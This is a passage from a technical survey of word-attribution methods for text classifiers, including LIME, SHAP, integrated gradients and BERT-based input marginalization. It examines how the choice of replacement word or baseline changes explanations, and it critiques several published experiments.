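*Double Trouble* also compares the explanations with words that people highlighted as reasons for the label. For a positive review that begins "Mr. Tsai is a very original artist in his medium", the overlap with the human highlights (Jaccard similarity) was 0.17 for input marginalization and 0.80 for deletion.

Precision is the share of an explanation's highlighted words that people also highlighted, and recall is the share of people's highlighted words that the explanation also highlighted. Input marginalization had a precision of 0.33 and a recall of 0.25, while deletion had a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 1.00. These figures would fit a case in which people highlighted four words, deletion highlighted those four and one more, and input marginalization highlighted three, including one that people chose. Input marginalization would then have left out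 at least three of deletion's five words. The classifier and the sentence were the same, so changing the replacement method changed which words were highlighted.

Pham and colleagues chose this example to illustrate their argument, and the two methods are closer on average. On SST, the overlap was 0.238 for input marginalization and 0.276 for deletion, though input marginalization had higher precision (0.513 against 0.476). The gap in overlap was wider on e-SNLI, at 0.281 for input marginalization and 0.341 for deletion, based on words that all three annotators had marked. On MultiRC, the overlap was 0.044 for input marginalization and 0.089 for deletion. Low recall explains most of this result. Input marginalization found only 6% of the highlighted words, as one would expect in long passages where BERT can guess most of them.

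Human highlights show which words people find relevant, but a classifier may rely on other words, as the newsgroup classifier in the first section relied on "Posting" and "Host". The Tsai review shows that the explanation depends on the replacement, but the higher overlap with human highlights does not prove that the explanation produced by deletion is the faithful one.

### BERT's words inside LIME

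Leave-one-out removes a single word, so a fill-in has little lost accuracy to recover. On SST, accuracy fell by 3.52 points when the word was deleted and by 2.20 when BERT's suggestion replaced it. LIME's samples lowered accuracy far more, by 16.38 points on SST, 25.74 on e-SNLI and 17.85 on MultiRC. Pham and colleagues therefore expected fill-ins to help LIME more than they had helped leave-one-out.

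They ran the LIME package with 1,000 samples per sentence, once with deletion and once with BERT filling every gap. Averaging over many candidates would have been too slow, so they used only BERT's top prediction for each gap. They also tried a BERT model they had trained further on SST-2. The table gives the accuracy of the retrained classifiers, where lower is again better.

| Gaps in the retraining texts | Words removed | LIME with deletion | LIME with BERT | LIME with further-trained BERT |
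|---|---|---|---|---|
| deleted | 10% | 75.51 | 73.99 | 74.15 |
| deleted | 20% | 75.30 | 72.22 | 70.85 |
| deleted | 30% | 77.45 | 70.82 | 70.48 |
| filled by BERT | 10% | 78.14 | 74.13 | 76.19 |
| filled by BERT | 20% | 73.44 | 70.44 | 69.77 |
| filled by BERT | 30% | 70.57 | 70.48 | 67.61 |
| filled by further-trained BERT | 10% | 78.83 | 75.78 | 76.08 |
| filled by further-trained BERT | 20% | 74.47 | 71.33 | 70.92 |
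| filled by further-trained BERT | 30% | 72.18 | 68.76 | 71.08 |

LIME with BERT beat LIME with deletion in all nine rows, usually by about three points, though one difference, 0.09 points, is too small to mean anything. The rows where the test deletes words are the most convincing, because LIME with BERT still did better even though the test altered the text the same way LIME with deletion does.

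The largest difference, 6.63 points, comes from an odd result for plain LIME. When Pham and colleagues removed more of its top words, accuracy rose from 75.30% to 77.45%, although removing informative words should make the task harder. The removal may have revealed the label. If LIME's top words support the correct class, removing them takes the praise out of positive reviews and the criticism out of negative ones. A new classifier could then learn that a review with only critical words left was originally positive. This would make plain LIME look worse than it is, and the 30% row would exaggerate the benefit of fill-ins.

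Fill-in words did not clearly help or hurt LIME's agreement with human highlights. The overlap was 0.3193 with deletion, 0.3170 with fill-ins from BERT and 0.3127 with fill-ins from the further-trained BERT.

Of the published experiments, this one comes closest to running LIME on one text classifier with different replacements. But Pham and colleagues report only averages, so we cannot tell how often the top word changed.

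### When the fill-in restores the word

LIME's surrogate represents each sample only as a row of zeros and ones marking which words are present. If BERT fills a gap with the original word, the row has a 0 for a word that is still in the text. The classifier's score does not drop, which pushes the word's weight in the regression toward zero, as if the word did not matter.

The additive classifier from the section on rankings shows how large the error can be. Suppose BERT restores word *w* in a share *q* of the samples from which LIME removed it, and otherwise inserts words that add *e(r)* on average. If this happens independently of which other words are missing, LIME's coefficient is

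$$\beta_w = e(w) - \big[\, q\,e(w) + (1-q)\,e(r) \,\big] = (1-q)\,\big[\, e(w) - e(r) \,\big]$$

When BERT fills in a masked word, it sometimes restores the original, which shrinks the coefficients of predictable words more than those of surprising ones. Suppose one word adds +2.0 to the score and BERT restores it 80% of the time, while another adds +1.0 and BERT restores it 10% of the time. If the other fill-ins add nothing, the coefficients are 0.4 and 0.9. The weaker word ranks first, even though every text the classifier scored was fluent.

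Whether BERT restores a missing word depends on which other words are missing. BERT can guess "stepping" when "stone" follows, but many of LIME's samples lack both words. With less context, BERT restores fewer words than it does in leave-one-out, so restoration is less of a problem for LIME. This may be another reason why fill-ins helped LIME but not leave-one-out.

Preventing BERT from using the original word would keep the row correct, but *Double Trouble* points out that when BERT gives that word nearly all the probability, only implausible words remain, and the text becomes unnatural again. Changing the 0 to a 1 whenever BERT restores a word would also make the row match the text, but LIME would then have few samples without the predictable words, so their coefficients would be less precise.

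### When the fill-in carries information from other words

BERT predicts each fill-in from the words that remain, so keeping or removing one word changes the fill-ins in the other gaps. LIME then attributes the effect of those fill-ins to the remaining word that caused them.

Suppose, with invented values, that a review contains "Oscar", which adds nothing to the classifier's score, and "superb", which adds +1.7. When "superb" is missing but "Oscar" remains, BERT uses "Oscar" as context and fills in "brilliant", which adds +1.6. When both are missing, BERT lacks that context and fills in "fine", which adds +0.2. Any word it puts in place of "Oscar" adds nothing.

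| Words kept | What fills the gap at "superb" | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Oscar, superb | (no gap) | 1.7 |
| Oscar | brilliant | 1.6 |
| superb | (no gap) | 1.7 |
| neither | fine | 0.2 |

If all four versions count equally, the coefficients are

$$\beta_{\text{Oscar}} = \frac{1.7+1.6}{2} - \frac{1.7+0.2}{2} = 0.70, \qquad \beta_{\text{superb}} = \frac{1.7+1.7}{2} - \frac{1.6+0.2}{2} = 0.80$$

"Oscar", which the classifier does not use, gets almost as much weight as "superb". The explanation describes the combined behavior of BERT and the classifier. A fixed masking token may distort the classifier's output, but it cannot bring in associations from a second model.

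### Random words of the same kind

Filling the gaps with real words drawn from a list takes less computation. *Faithful and Robust Local Interpretability for Textual Predictions* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2023) introduced FRED, an explanation method that offers this as one of two options. Mask sampling replaces each removed word with UNK. Part-of-speech sampling replaces it with a random word of the same part of speech, or, if the removed word is positive or negative, with one of the opposite sentiment. In the review "poor drinks, decent food, great service", it might replace "great" with "awful".

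They considered using BERT instead but decided against it. Anchors, a method that searches for a small set of words that is enough to keep the prediction the same, can already use BERT to fill in words. Lopardo and colleagues found that this made Anchors ten times slower, even on short texts, without significantly improving the explanations. The sentences it produced were also often still meaningless.

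Replacing sentiment words with words of the opposite sentiment makes them look stronger. If "great" adds 2.0 to an additive score and its replacement subtracts 1.5, the difference is 3.5, whereas a neutral replacement would give 2.0. A word such as "film" is replaced by another neutral noun, so its attribution hardly changes. Opposite-sentiment replacements are useful for seeing which opinions could reverse a prediction. But using them means assuming that sentiment matters, so a user who wants to know whether a classifier relies on sentiment or on film titles would get an explanation biased towards sentiment.

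In FRED's own tests on restaurant reviews with a RoBERTa classifier, mask sampling did better than part-of-speech sampling. The area under the curve for removing the top words was 0.146 with mask sampling and 0.198 with part-of-speech sampling, where lower is better. On longer film reviews, the areas were 0.204 and 0.328. However, the tests removed words by replacing them with UNK, the same replacement that mask sampling uses.

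Part-of-speech sampling did better with a random forest that classifies tweets, even though the test was biased against it. Its comprehensiveness was 0.386, compared with 0.295 for mask sampling (higher is better). Because of that bias, this result is stronger evidence than a win for mask sampling would have been, but it comes from one dataset and one old-fashioned type of classifier.

### Letting a large language model write the samples

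Newer methods use large language models, which write more fluent text than BERT and can follow instructions about what to change. *LLiMe* (Angiulli, De Luca and colleagues, 2025) uses one to generate all the altered texts around the input. These texts may contain words that the original did not, and the procedure ensures they cover every class the classifier can predict. LIME with deletion cannot guarantee this coverage, because removing words from a review that is positive throughout may never produce a sample that the classifier labels negative. LLiMe's explanations also include edits that would change the prediction, such as replacing one word with another.

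Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026) object in *LIME-LLM* that a free paraphrase changes vocabulary, grammar and tone at once, so a linear model cannot separate their effects on the score. Their method keeps LIME's rows of zeros and ones. For each row, a language model writes one text, leaving every word marked 1 unchanged and filling only the gaps left by the words marked 0.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 fills the gaps in two ways. A neutral infill uses words that should preserve the classifier's original prediction, while a boundary infill uses words that should push the prediction to another class. If "superb" is missing from a positive review, a neutral infill might be "excellent" and a boundary infill "dreadful". Each explanation uses ten samples of each kind, all from a single request. LIME-LLM then fits a weighted linear model as LIME does, but the weights also depend on how close each sample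 is in meaning to the original.

Mihaila and colleagues tested the method on BERT classifiers with 150 sentences, 50 each from SST-2, HateXplain (social-media posts labelled for hate speech) and CoLA (sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical). They used only sentences that the classifier had labelled correctly, and only ungrammatical ones from CoLA.

The main measure is ROC-AUC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen word that people marked as important has a higher attribution than a randomly chosen unmarked word. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores 0.5.

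| Method | SST-2 | HateXplain | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| LLiMe | 0.439 | 0.480 | 0.391 |
| SHAP | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.544 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

Mihaila and colleagues report that LIME-LLM improves on LIME by 34% on SST-2, 87% on HateXplain and 135% on CoLA. These percentages are correct, but they are largest on the datasets where plain LIME did far worse than chance.

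### Why did plain LIME score below chance?

LIME's score of 0.255 on CoLA means that it ranked a marked word above an unmarked one only about a quarter of the time. If broken sentences merely made its attributions meaningless, the score would be close to 0.5, so the result cannot be noise. LIME's ranking contained information, but in reverse order. Reversing the ranking would give 0.745 on CoLA and 0.664 on HateXplain, both higher than LIME-LLM's scores.

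Unnatural text alone is also an unlikely cause, because SHAP hides words too and scored above 0.5 on all three datasets. LIME may instead have explained the wrong class. Classes are numbered from 0, and the LIME package explains class 1 unless the user asks for another. Other software, such as ferret, avoids this problem by passing LIME the class to be explained. In the usual numbering, class 1 is "acceptable" in CoLA, "normal" in HateXplain and "positive" in SST-2.

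Mihaila and colleagues used only unacceptable sentences from CoLA and only hateful or offensive posts from HateXplain. Explaining class 1 would therefore have reversed the sign of the attributions for every CoLA sentence and probably for most HateXplain posts. On SST-2, where half the sentences were positive, the scores for reversed and correct explanations would have averaged about 0.5. This pattern matches the scores in the table, and Mihaila and colleagues report running LIME with default parameters. But they do not state which class they explained, so this mistake is a guess that only their code could confirm.

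Their description of the default settings contains another discrepancy. They give LIME's kernel width, or bandwidth, as 0.75, but the default is 25 in both LIME's text explainer and DIANNA's wrapper. With a width of 0.75, a sample missing one word out of 20 would have a weight of 0.003 instead of 0.995, and LIME would almost ignore samples missing two or more words. If they used the default, as they say, only the number in the paper is wrong.

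SHAP is a safer comparison than LIME, since its scores show no sign of a reversal. LIME-LLM improves on SHAP by 29% on SST-2, 20% on HateXplain and 10% on CoLA. On a second measure, which is more sensitive to unmarked words near the top of the list, LIME-LLM scored below SHAP on SST-2 (0.425 against 0.455). Its small lead over Integrated Gradients on SST-2 could also be due to the choice of sentences, since the test used only 50 per dataset.

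### A different question

Boundary infills change what the attributions mean. With a fixed replacement, LIME measures how the score changes when a word is replaced by something chosen without regard to the result. In a boundary infill, the language model picks a replacement intended to reverse the prediction. For a positive review and an additive classifier, this makes the replacement's contribution, *e(r)*, as low as possible, so the attribution *e(w)* − *e(r)* is large even if the original word's contribution, *e(w)*, was small.

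Attributions computed with plausible fill-in words show which words a user could edit to reverse the decision. That is useful for rewriting a rejected application, but less useful for understanding why the classifier rejected it. For example, "start" in "Slow start" may add nothing to a review's score, yet replacing it with "disaster" could make the review negative.

LIME-LLM also selects words to mask partly by how important they seem beforehand. It favors words with "high prior attribution", such as strong sentiment words, so that the language model can reverse the label. People also tend to highlight strong sentiment words, so this selection could raise agreement with their highlights before the classifier has scored anything. With 20 samples and sentences of about 20 words, the surrogate has roughly as many coefficients as samples, so the samples provide little evidence about words that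 are seldom masked.

The human highlights may not be entirely independent of language models either. Mihaila and colleagues first say that people annotated the test sentences from SST-2 and CoLA, but in an appendix they describe people verifying highlights that a language model had generated. They chose Claude 3.5 Sonnet to generate the highlights, and LIME-LLM uses a later Claude model to write its samples. If annotators mostly accepted Claude's suggestions, the test could favour explanations that depend on which words Claude selects, much as a test that fills gaps with BERT favours input marginalization. Even without this problem, the experiments would show only that the explanations agree with people, not that they are faithful to the classifier.

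The choice of language model also affected the results. With the same classifiers and sentences, replacing Claude with GPT-4.1 lowered the score from 0.681 to 0.578 on SST-2 and from 0.626 to 0.550 on HateXplain. Gemini 3 Flash scored higher than Claude on HateXplain (0.659 against 0.626) but lower on CoLA (0.544 against 0.598). A user who replaces the masking token with a language model therefore still has to choose which model to use, and that choice affects the explanation.

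## Do other attribution methods have the same problem?

Other methods that score a word by its absence have the same problem. They must give the classifier an input without the word, and whatever replaces the word affects the score. SHAP, leave-one-out and integrated gradients (which follows the model's output from a baseline to the real input) all require choosing a replacement. Researchers disagree about whether any replacement is the correct one.

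### The choices behind a removal method

*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) describes 26 explanation methods, including LIME and SHAP, as combinations of three choices: how the method removes features, which model output it analyses, and how it summarises the results. The choices are independent, so any way of removing features can be combined with any way of summarising. The paper's list includes LIME for images and tabular data but not for text, so the table below applies the same scheme to the text methods in this report.

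| Method | What stands in for a removed word | Output studied | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | nothing, or a masking token | score for one class | coefficients of a linear model |
| SHAP | usually the tokenizer's mask token | score for one class | average effect of adding the word, over all orders |
| Leave-one-out | deletion or any replacement | score for one class | effect of removing the word from the full text |
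| Input marginalization | BERT's suggestions | log-odds of one class | effect of removing the word from the full text |

Most models need a value for every feature, so a method can't simply withhold one. A text classifier accepts texts of any length, so a method can delete words, but deletion also gives the classifier a particular new text to score.

Covert and colleagues add the formal requirement that once a method has removed a feature, the model's output must no longer depend on that feature's original value. Blurring part of an image fails this test because a large object, such as a mountain, stays recognisable. LIME for tables also fails because it always draws a replacement that differs from the original value. By the same standard, FRED's part-of-speech sampling does not fully remove a word, since the replacement depends on the original word's part of speech and sentiment.

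One way to avoid a stand-in is to train a separate model for every combination of features, so that no model is missing an input it was trained on. A 20-word text would require more than a million models. The explanation would also describe all of those models together instead of the single model the user wanted to explain.

### What SHAP uses for a missing feature

SHAP's attributions are Shapley values, which come from a branch of game theory concerned with dividing a group's earnings among its members. Let *v(S)* be the model's score when only the features in the set *S* are present. The Shapley value of feature *i* is the average change in the score when *i* joins the features already present, taken over every order in which the *n* features could arrive:

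$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The values add up to the score with all features present minus the score with none. The formula takes *v(S)* as given, but someone has to decide how to compute it when features are missing. There are three common definitions:

- A fixed baseline *r* supplies the missing values, so *v(S)* = *f*(*x_S*, *r*).
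- Background data supply them, drawn without regard to the features that remain, and *v(S)* is the average score over many draws.
- Background data supply them, but only from cases that agree with the features that remain, and *v(S)* is again the average score.

The second and third definitions are called marginal and conditional. Suppose a classifier returns 1 if a text contains "Francisco" and 0 otherwise, and ignores "San". Suppose also that half the texts in the background data contain both words and half contain neither. The text being explained contains both.

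| Words kept | Fixed baseline with neither word | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| San | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Francisco | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Attribution of "San"** | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| **Attribution of "Francisco"** | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The marginal version gives all the credit to "Francisco", the only word the classifier uses. The conditional version splits the credit equally between the two words, because in these data "Francisco" always appears when "San" does. Leave-one-out with conditional draws would give both words zero, since each can be inferred from the other. Input marginalization gave the words in "hot air balloons" near-zero attributions for the same reason.

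Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, found this with real data. They trained a linear model on the records of 442 diabetes patients, and it used only three of the ten features. Conditional Shapley values gave credit to the seven unused features, while a fixed baseline gave them zero. In an audit for discrimination, the conditional version could suggest that a model relies on a feature it never uses. Sundararajan and Najmi also object that the proof often used to justify SHAP, that the Shapley value is the only method with certain desirable properties, means little when different definitions of *v* lead to such different attributions.

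The case for the conditional version is that it avoids impossible inputs. In the example, the marginal version makes the classifier score texts with "San" but no "Francisco", which never occur in the data. Covert and colleagues argue that conditional averaging is the only approach consistent with the standard rules of probability. *InstaSHAP* (2025) raises a related objection to fixed baselines and marginal draws, which is that they overemphasise the model's formula at the expense of the statistical structure of the data. According to *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), the conditional version has become standard in research on Shapley values. The SHAP software, however, used marginal draws by default when Covert and colleagues described it in 2020. (For text, it uses a mask token.)

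The better version depends partly on what the user wants to know. The marginal version is better for finding out which inputs the model uses. The conditional version also gives credit to inputs that are correlated with them, which could help an auditor who suspects that a model uses postcode as a proxy for ethnicity.

The conditional version is also hard to use on text, because it needs background cases that match the remaining features, and few texts in any dataset contain the same 15 words in the same places. Sundararajan and Najmi show that if every value in a patient's record is unique, fixing any single feature leaves only that patient in the data, so all ten features get the same attribution whatever the model does. Adding a tiny amount of random noise to the diabetes data was enough to cause this. With text, a language model has to guess the missing words instead, as in input marginalization.

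### Integrated gradients and the black whale

Integrated gradients doesn't remove features one by one, so it is not among the 26 methods, but it also needs a baseline. It starts from the baseline *x′* and moves in a straight line to the real input *x*, adding up the model's gradient along the way. The gradient measures how fast the output *F* changes as each input number changes. The attribution of input number *i* is

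$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. Software approximates the integral with a sum, often with 50 to 500 steps. For text, the input numbers are the coordinates of the word embeddings, and a word's attribution is the sum of its coordinates' attributions.

The gradient at the real input alone can be misleading. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020) explain in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* that along the path from the baseline to the real input, a network's output often rises quickly at first and then flattens. The gradient at the real input is then close to zero, even for pixels that the prediction depends on. Adding up the gradients along the whole path captures the rise.

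The attributions always sum to the difference between the two outputs, a property called completeness:

$$\sum_i \text{IG}_i = F(x) - F(x')$$

If a review scores 3.0, its words' attributions sum to 3.0 when the baseline scores 0 and to 1.9 when the baseline scores 1.1. Completeness holds for every baseline, so it cannot be used to judge whether a given baseline is good.

If a feature has the same value in the input and the baseline, the factor *x_i* − *x′_i* is zero and so is the attribution, however much the model relies on the feature. Sturmfels and colleagues show this with photographs. When the baseline is a black image, black pixels get zero attribution, even if they belong to the object in the picture. In a photograph of a killer whale, the explanation leaves out the black parts of the whale. A baseline of a different colour causes the same problem for pixels of that colour.

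They also describe a medical model in which dangerously low blood sugar raises a patient's risk. An all-zeros baseline gives no importance to a recorded blood sugar of 0, although that level would be fatal. Using the average patient as the baseline doesn't remove the problem. In an example from *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022), a person's height and weight get attributions of zero because both are average.

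SHAP with a fixed baseline also misses features that already equal the baseline, because replacing a value with an identical one changes nothing. Exact matches are rare in text, since film reviews, for example, seldom contain "[MASK]". Integrated gradients can have a similar problem with near matches. If a word's embedding is close to the baseline's, every factor *x_i* − *x′_i* is small, so the word gets a small attribution unless the gradient is large.

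For a linear model, the gradient is the same everywhere, so integrated gradients gives each feature an attribution equal to the model's weight times *x_i* − *x′_i*. Garreau and Mardaoui proved that LIME produces the same result for a linear model of an image. In simple cases, the two methods therefore depend on the baseline in the same way, although LIME fits a regression and integrated gradients follows a path.

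### [MASK], [PAD] or zero?

Researchers have compared text baselines for integrated gradients more directly than replacements for LIME, but they have reached different conclusions.

Enguehard (2023), in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, argues for [MASK] over the more common [PAD]. He says that [PAD] is untrained, so its embedding could be close to some words and far from others. Training teaches the model to use [MASK] in place of any word, so its embedding should ideally be about equally close to all of them. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* also recommends [MASK], but suggests avoiding [PAD] for the opposite reason, that training may have changed its embedding. Both explanations are conjectures about embeddings, and neither establishes how a particular classifier will respond to the token.

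In Enguehard's experiments on three sets of film reviews, ordinary integrated gradients improved greatly when [MASK] replaced [PAD] as the baseline. Previous work had found that Discretized Integrated Gradients, which moves from the baseline to the input through real words, did better than the ordinary version, but with [MASK] the ordinary version did better on 26 of 27 measurements.

Enguehard's sequential version of integrated gradients worked about equally well with [MASK] or [PAD]. Ordinary integrated gradients moves all the words away from the baseline at once, so its path starts from a text made entirely of one of these tokens. The sequential version changes one word at a time and leaves the rest of the sentence intact, so much less of the input is unfamiliar to the model.

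Apart from numerical error, the sequential method ranks words exactly as leave-one-out with [MASK] does, but it needs much more computation. By completeness, a word's total before rescaling equals *F(x)* minus the output when [MASK] replaces that word alone, which is the word's leave-one-out score. The rescaling divides every word's total by the same number, so it doesn't change the ranking. The method's good results may also be partly due to the tests, which mask the top-ranked words. If the tests use [MASK] for this, they favour leave-one-out with [MASK], just as a test that deletes words favours leave-one-out with deletion.

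The creators of integrated gradients recommended a baseline for which the model's output is near zero. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*, published in December 2024, checked this for texts made up only of [MASK] or only of [PAD]:

| Number of tokens | Output for [MASK] | Output for [PAD] | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.36 | 1.40 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 0.48 | 0.97 | 0.49 |
| 25 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
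| 50 | 0.08 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 0.07 | 1.12 | 1.05 |

How neutral a token is depends on the length of the text as well as on the token. [MASK] is close to neutral at 25 tokens or more but not in very short texts, and a single [MASK] is hardly better than a single [PAD].

These differences are small when averaged over the tokens. At 100 tokens, switching from [PAD] to [MASK] raises the sum of the attributions by 1.05, or about 0.01 per token. At ten tokens, it raises the sum by 0.49, or about 0.05 per token. If the change were spread evenly, it could reorder weak words but would rarely affect the strongest ones. But completeness determines only the sum of the attributions, so some words' attributions may change much more than others.

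A third study, *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues, 2025), found that the baseline made little difference and that [MASK] was the worst choice on two of its measures. The researchers explained the outputs of BERTAgent, a RoBERTa model that scores how strongly a text expresses agency (the pursuit of goals). They used about 4,700 tweets and sentences and tried four baselines: zero vectors, [MASK], [PAD], and the average of all vocabulary embeddings. They left the start and end tokens unchanged in every baseline.

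All four baselines performed similarly on comprehensiveness and sufficiency, but [MASK] was slightly but consistently worse, and the difference was statistically significant. Zero vectors had the output closest to zero at nearly every text length. [MASK] did best on approximation error, but this measures only how accurately the software computes the integral, not how well the baseline represents absence. Aghababaei and colleagues chose zero vectors. They also tried Enguehard's sequential method with a zero baseline and found that it took about ten times as long as ordinary integrated gradients and improved only comprehensiveness, and only for very short texts.

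Part of the disagreement comes from the classifiers. Hase and colleagues pointed out that if a classifier is fine-tuned without [MASK], its score for [MASK] is largely due to chance, so [MASK] may happen to be neutral for one fine-tuned model and zero vectors for another. Architecture alone cannot be the reason, since Enguehard's experiments also included RoBERTa.

The measures also differ. The December 2024 table measures only the total to be divided among the words, while comprehensiveness depends mainly on which words rank highest, so a baseline can do badly on one and well on the other. A zero output also means different things for different models. BERTAgent's scores run from negative to positive, so zero means neutral, but for a classifier that returns a probability, zero would mean certainty that the text does not belong to the class.

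*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, an August 2026 paper by the company Guide Labs, describes the company's own model, Steerling-8B. Guide Labs trained the model with [MASK] from the start instead of looking for a token that an existing model treats as neutral. During training, software replaces each token with [MASK] with a probability *t* between 0 and 1, and the model learns to restore the originals. Unlike in BERT's pre-training, some texts have almost no tokens masked and others almost all.

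If every *t* is equally likely during training, then every number of masked tokens is equally likely too, which is almost exactly how LIME decides how many words to remove. A model trained this way would already have been trained on texts with as many gaps as LIME's samples have. By the paper's definition, a baseline is valid only if the model has been trained on inputs altered in the same way, so [MASK] is a valid baseline for Steerling-8B but not for most fine-tuned BERT classifiers.

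Even when a model has been trained with the masking token, it can be unclear how to divide credit between words. Covert and colleagues point out that a model trained with missing values learns to approximate the probability of each answer given only the remaining features, which is the conditional version of removal. If such a model can predict "Francisco" from "San", masking "Francisco" alone should barely change its output, and the word should get little credit.

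### Is there a correct baseline?

Lu (2025), in *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations*, argues that a stand-in should carry no information about the class. If *y* is the class and *x′* the stand-in, the condition is

$$p(y \mid x') = p(y)$$

Seeing the stand-in should not change the probability of any class. If 70% of reviews are positive, a neutral stand-in gives a 0.7 probability of a positive review, not 0.5.

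Lu illustrates the problem with the review "plot is fun but confusing", which a BERT classifier labels negative. When a language model replaces "confusing" with "brief", the probability that the review is negative is 0.03. Also replacing "plot" with "practice" raises it to 0.51. "Plot" therefore appears to make the review less negative, but only because "practice" raises the probability so much. In Lu's reference ranking, "plot" is the second most important word for the negative label, but that ranking is uncertain because Lu chose it by testing several rankings proposed by researchers.

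The best argument for neutrality is that an attribution should describe the word, not its replacement. In the additive classifier from the section on rankings, only a neutral replacement achieves this. Neutrality is also fairly easy to check for a fixed token. But Lu acknowledges that neutrality is necessary, not sufficient, because a token can be neutral on its own and still act like a negation next to "good". Lu's method therefore uses many fill-in words instead of looking for one perfect replacement, and weights them by how uncertain they leave the classifier.

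Others argue for averaging over many baselines. Expected gradients, a variant of integrated gradients that Sturmfels and colleagues describe, computes the attributions with many different baselines from a distribution *D*, usually the training data, and takes their mean:

$$\text{EG}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D}\big[\text{IG}_i(x, x')\big]$$

The argument for averaging over baselines is that not knowing a value is different from knowing that it is zero. A patient whose blood sugar is unknown could have any level found among patients, and averaging takes all of those levels into account. It also greatly reduces the blind spot, because a black pixel matches some of the baselines but not all of them. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) shows mathematically that marginal Shapley values are exactly the average of the Shapley values for each single baseline in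 the background data, so anyone who accepts the marginal definition should average the attributions. Averaging the baselines first and computing the attributions once gives the same answer only for linear models.

Averaging still requires choosing a distribution, and Sturmfels and colleagues ask whether it only postpones the problem. Their tests on 1,000 images did not settle which baseline is best. Baselines from the training data and random noise did well when the test removed the highest-ranked pixels. A blurred image did equally well when the test removed pixels by blurring them, another case where a test favours a method that uses the same replacement. *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) criticises expected gradients for often giving too much importance to irrelevant background.

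Averaging can also hide disagreement between baselines. If a word gets +0.4 with half the baselines and −0.4 with the other half, its average is zero, the same as for a word the classifier ignores. Drawing replacement words from unrelated reviews also produces odd mixtures such as "Slow of but the acting 1998 superb the". Averaging over many such samples makes the result more stable, but the samples are still unnatural.

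The remaining position is that the baseline should match the comparison the user has in mind. *GANMEX*, a method for explaining image classifiers, generates baselines for questions like "why this class and not that one?" It criticises the common practice of using one uniform value for every question. A doctor who asks why a patient is at higher risk than a healthy person should use a healthy person's blood sugar as the baseline. The patient with a level of 0 then differs from the baseline, so the explanation can show how much blood sugar contributes to the risk.

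This position has the advantage of explaining why the other two give different answers. Comparing the text with a neutral baseline shows why the classifier is not undecided, while comparing it with an average over the training data shows why its score differs from that of a typical text. If most reviews in the data are positive, a mildly positive word can correctly count towards a positive classification in the first comparison and against it in the second.

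Whoever chooses the baseline, the input used for comparison, can influence the explanation. Suppose a lender's model relies heavily on postcode, and the lender explains a rejection by comparing the applicant with a successful one from the same postcode. Postcode has the same value in both applications, so integrated gradients and SHAP with this baseline both give it an attribution of zero. Such an explanation is of little use to the applicant unless the lender states the baseline.

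The most defensible rule seems to be to choose a baseline that fits the question being asked, but the model's score for that baseline must also be meaningful. Few people would want to know why a classifier scores a film review higher than a row of UNKWORDZ tokens.

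## Does the replacement matter when explaining a language model's answer to a prompt?

The replacement can matter even more for a language model than for a classifier, because a language model may respond to the gap itself by asking about the missing word, trying to fill it in or declining to answer. A classifier can only return scores for its classes. Developers of current tools for explaining prompts have hardly tested how much the tools' attributions depend on the replacement.

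### What changes when the model writes text

LIME needs a number to explain, and a written answer does not come with one. A tool can use the probability of a single word, the probability of the whole answer, or the similarity in meaning between the original answer and a new one. Most language models are autoregressive, which means that they write one token at a time, based on the prompt and the tokens already written. The log-probability of an answer *y* to a prompt *x* is therefore a sum over its tokens:

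$$\log p(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here *y_t* is the answer's token at position *t*, and *y_{<t}* is the sequence of answer tokens before it. Many tools keep the original answer fixed and compute its probability given an altered prompt.

A fixed answer can contain information that the tool removed from the prompt. Suppose the prompt states that a dog is called Rex and the answer mentions "Rex" three times. Without the name in the prompt, the first "Rex" becomes much less probable, but the model can predict the other two from the first. Having the model write a new answer avoids this problem, but the answers may then differ by chance even when the prompt stays the same.

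BERT was trained to fill in [MASK], but most autoregressive models have no mask token that they were trained to treat as a missing word, so they process a placeholder as part of the prompt. Models trained with [MASK] from the start, such as Steerling-8B, are an exception. The table shows what could happen when a tool removes "penicillin" from an invented prompt, "The patient is allergic to penicillin. Which antibiotic is suitable?"

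| Replacement | First sentence of the prompt | What the model could take it for |
|---|---|---|
| deletion | The patient is allergic to. | a typing error |
| underscores | The patient is allergic to \_\_\_\_. | a blank to fill in |
| "[REDACTED]" | The patient is allergic to [REDACTED]. | information that someone withheld |
| "latex" | The patient is allergic to latex. | a different fact about the patient |

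With any of the first three replacements, the original answer may become less probable partly because the allergy is unknown and partly because the prompt looks damaged. The reply "Please tell me what the patient is allergic to" is sensible, but it does not show how the word "penicillin" affected the original answer.

### How unusual are prompts with gaps?

In *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods in Autoregressive Language Models*, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024) measured how unusual different replacements make a text. They used two versions of Gemma-2b, a small language model from Google. They fine-tuned one for each classification task and used the other, which had general training in following instructions, as is.

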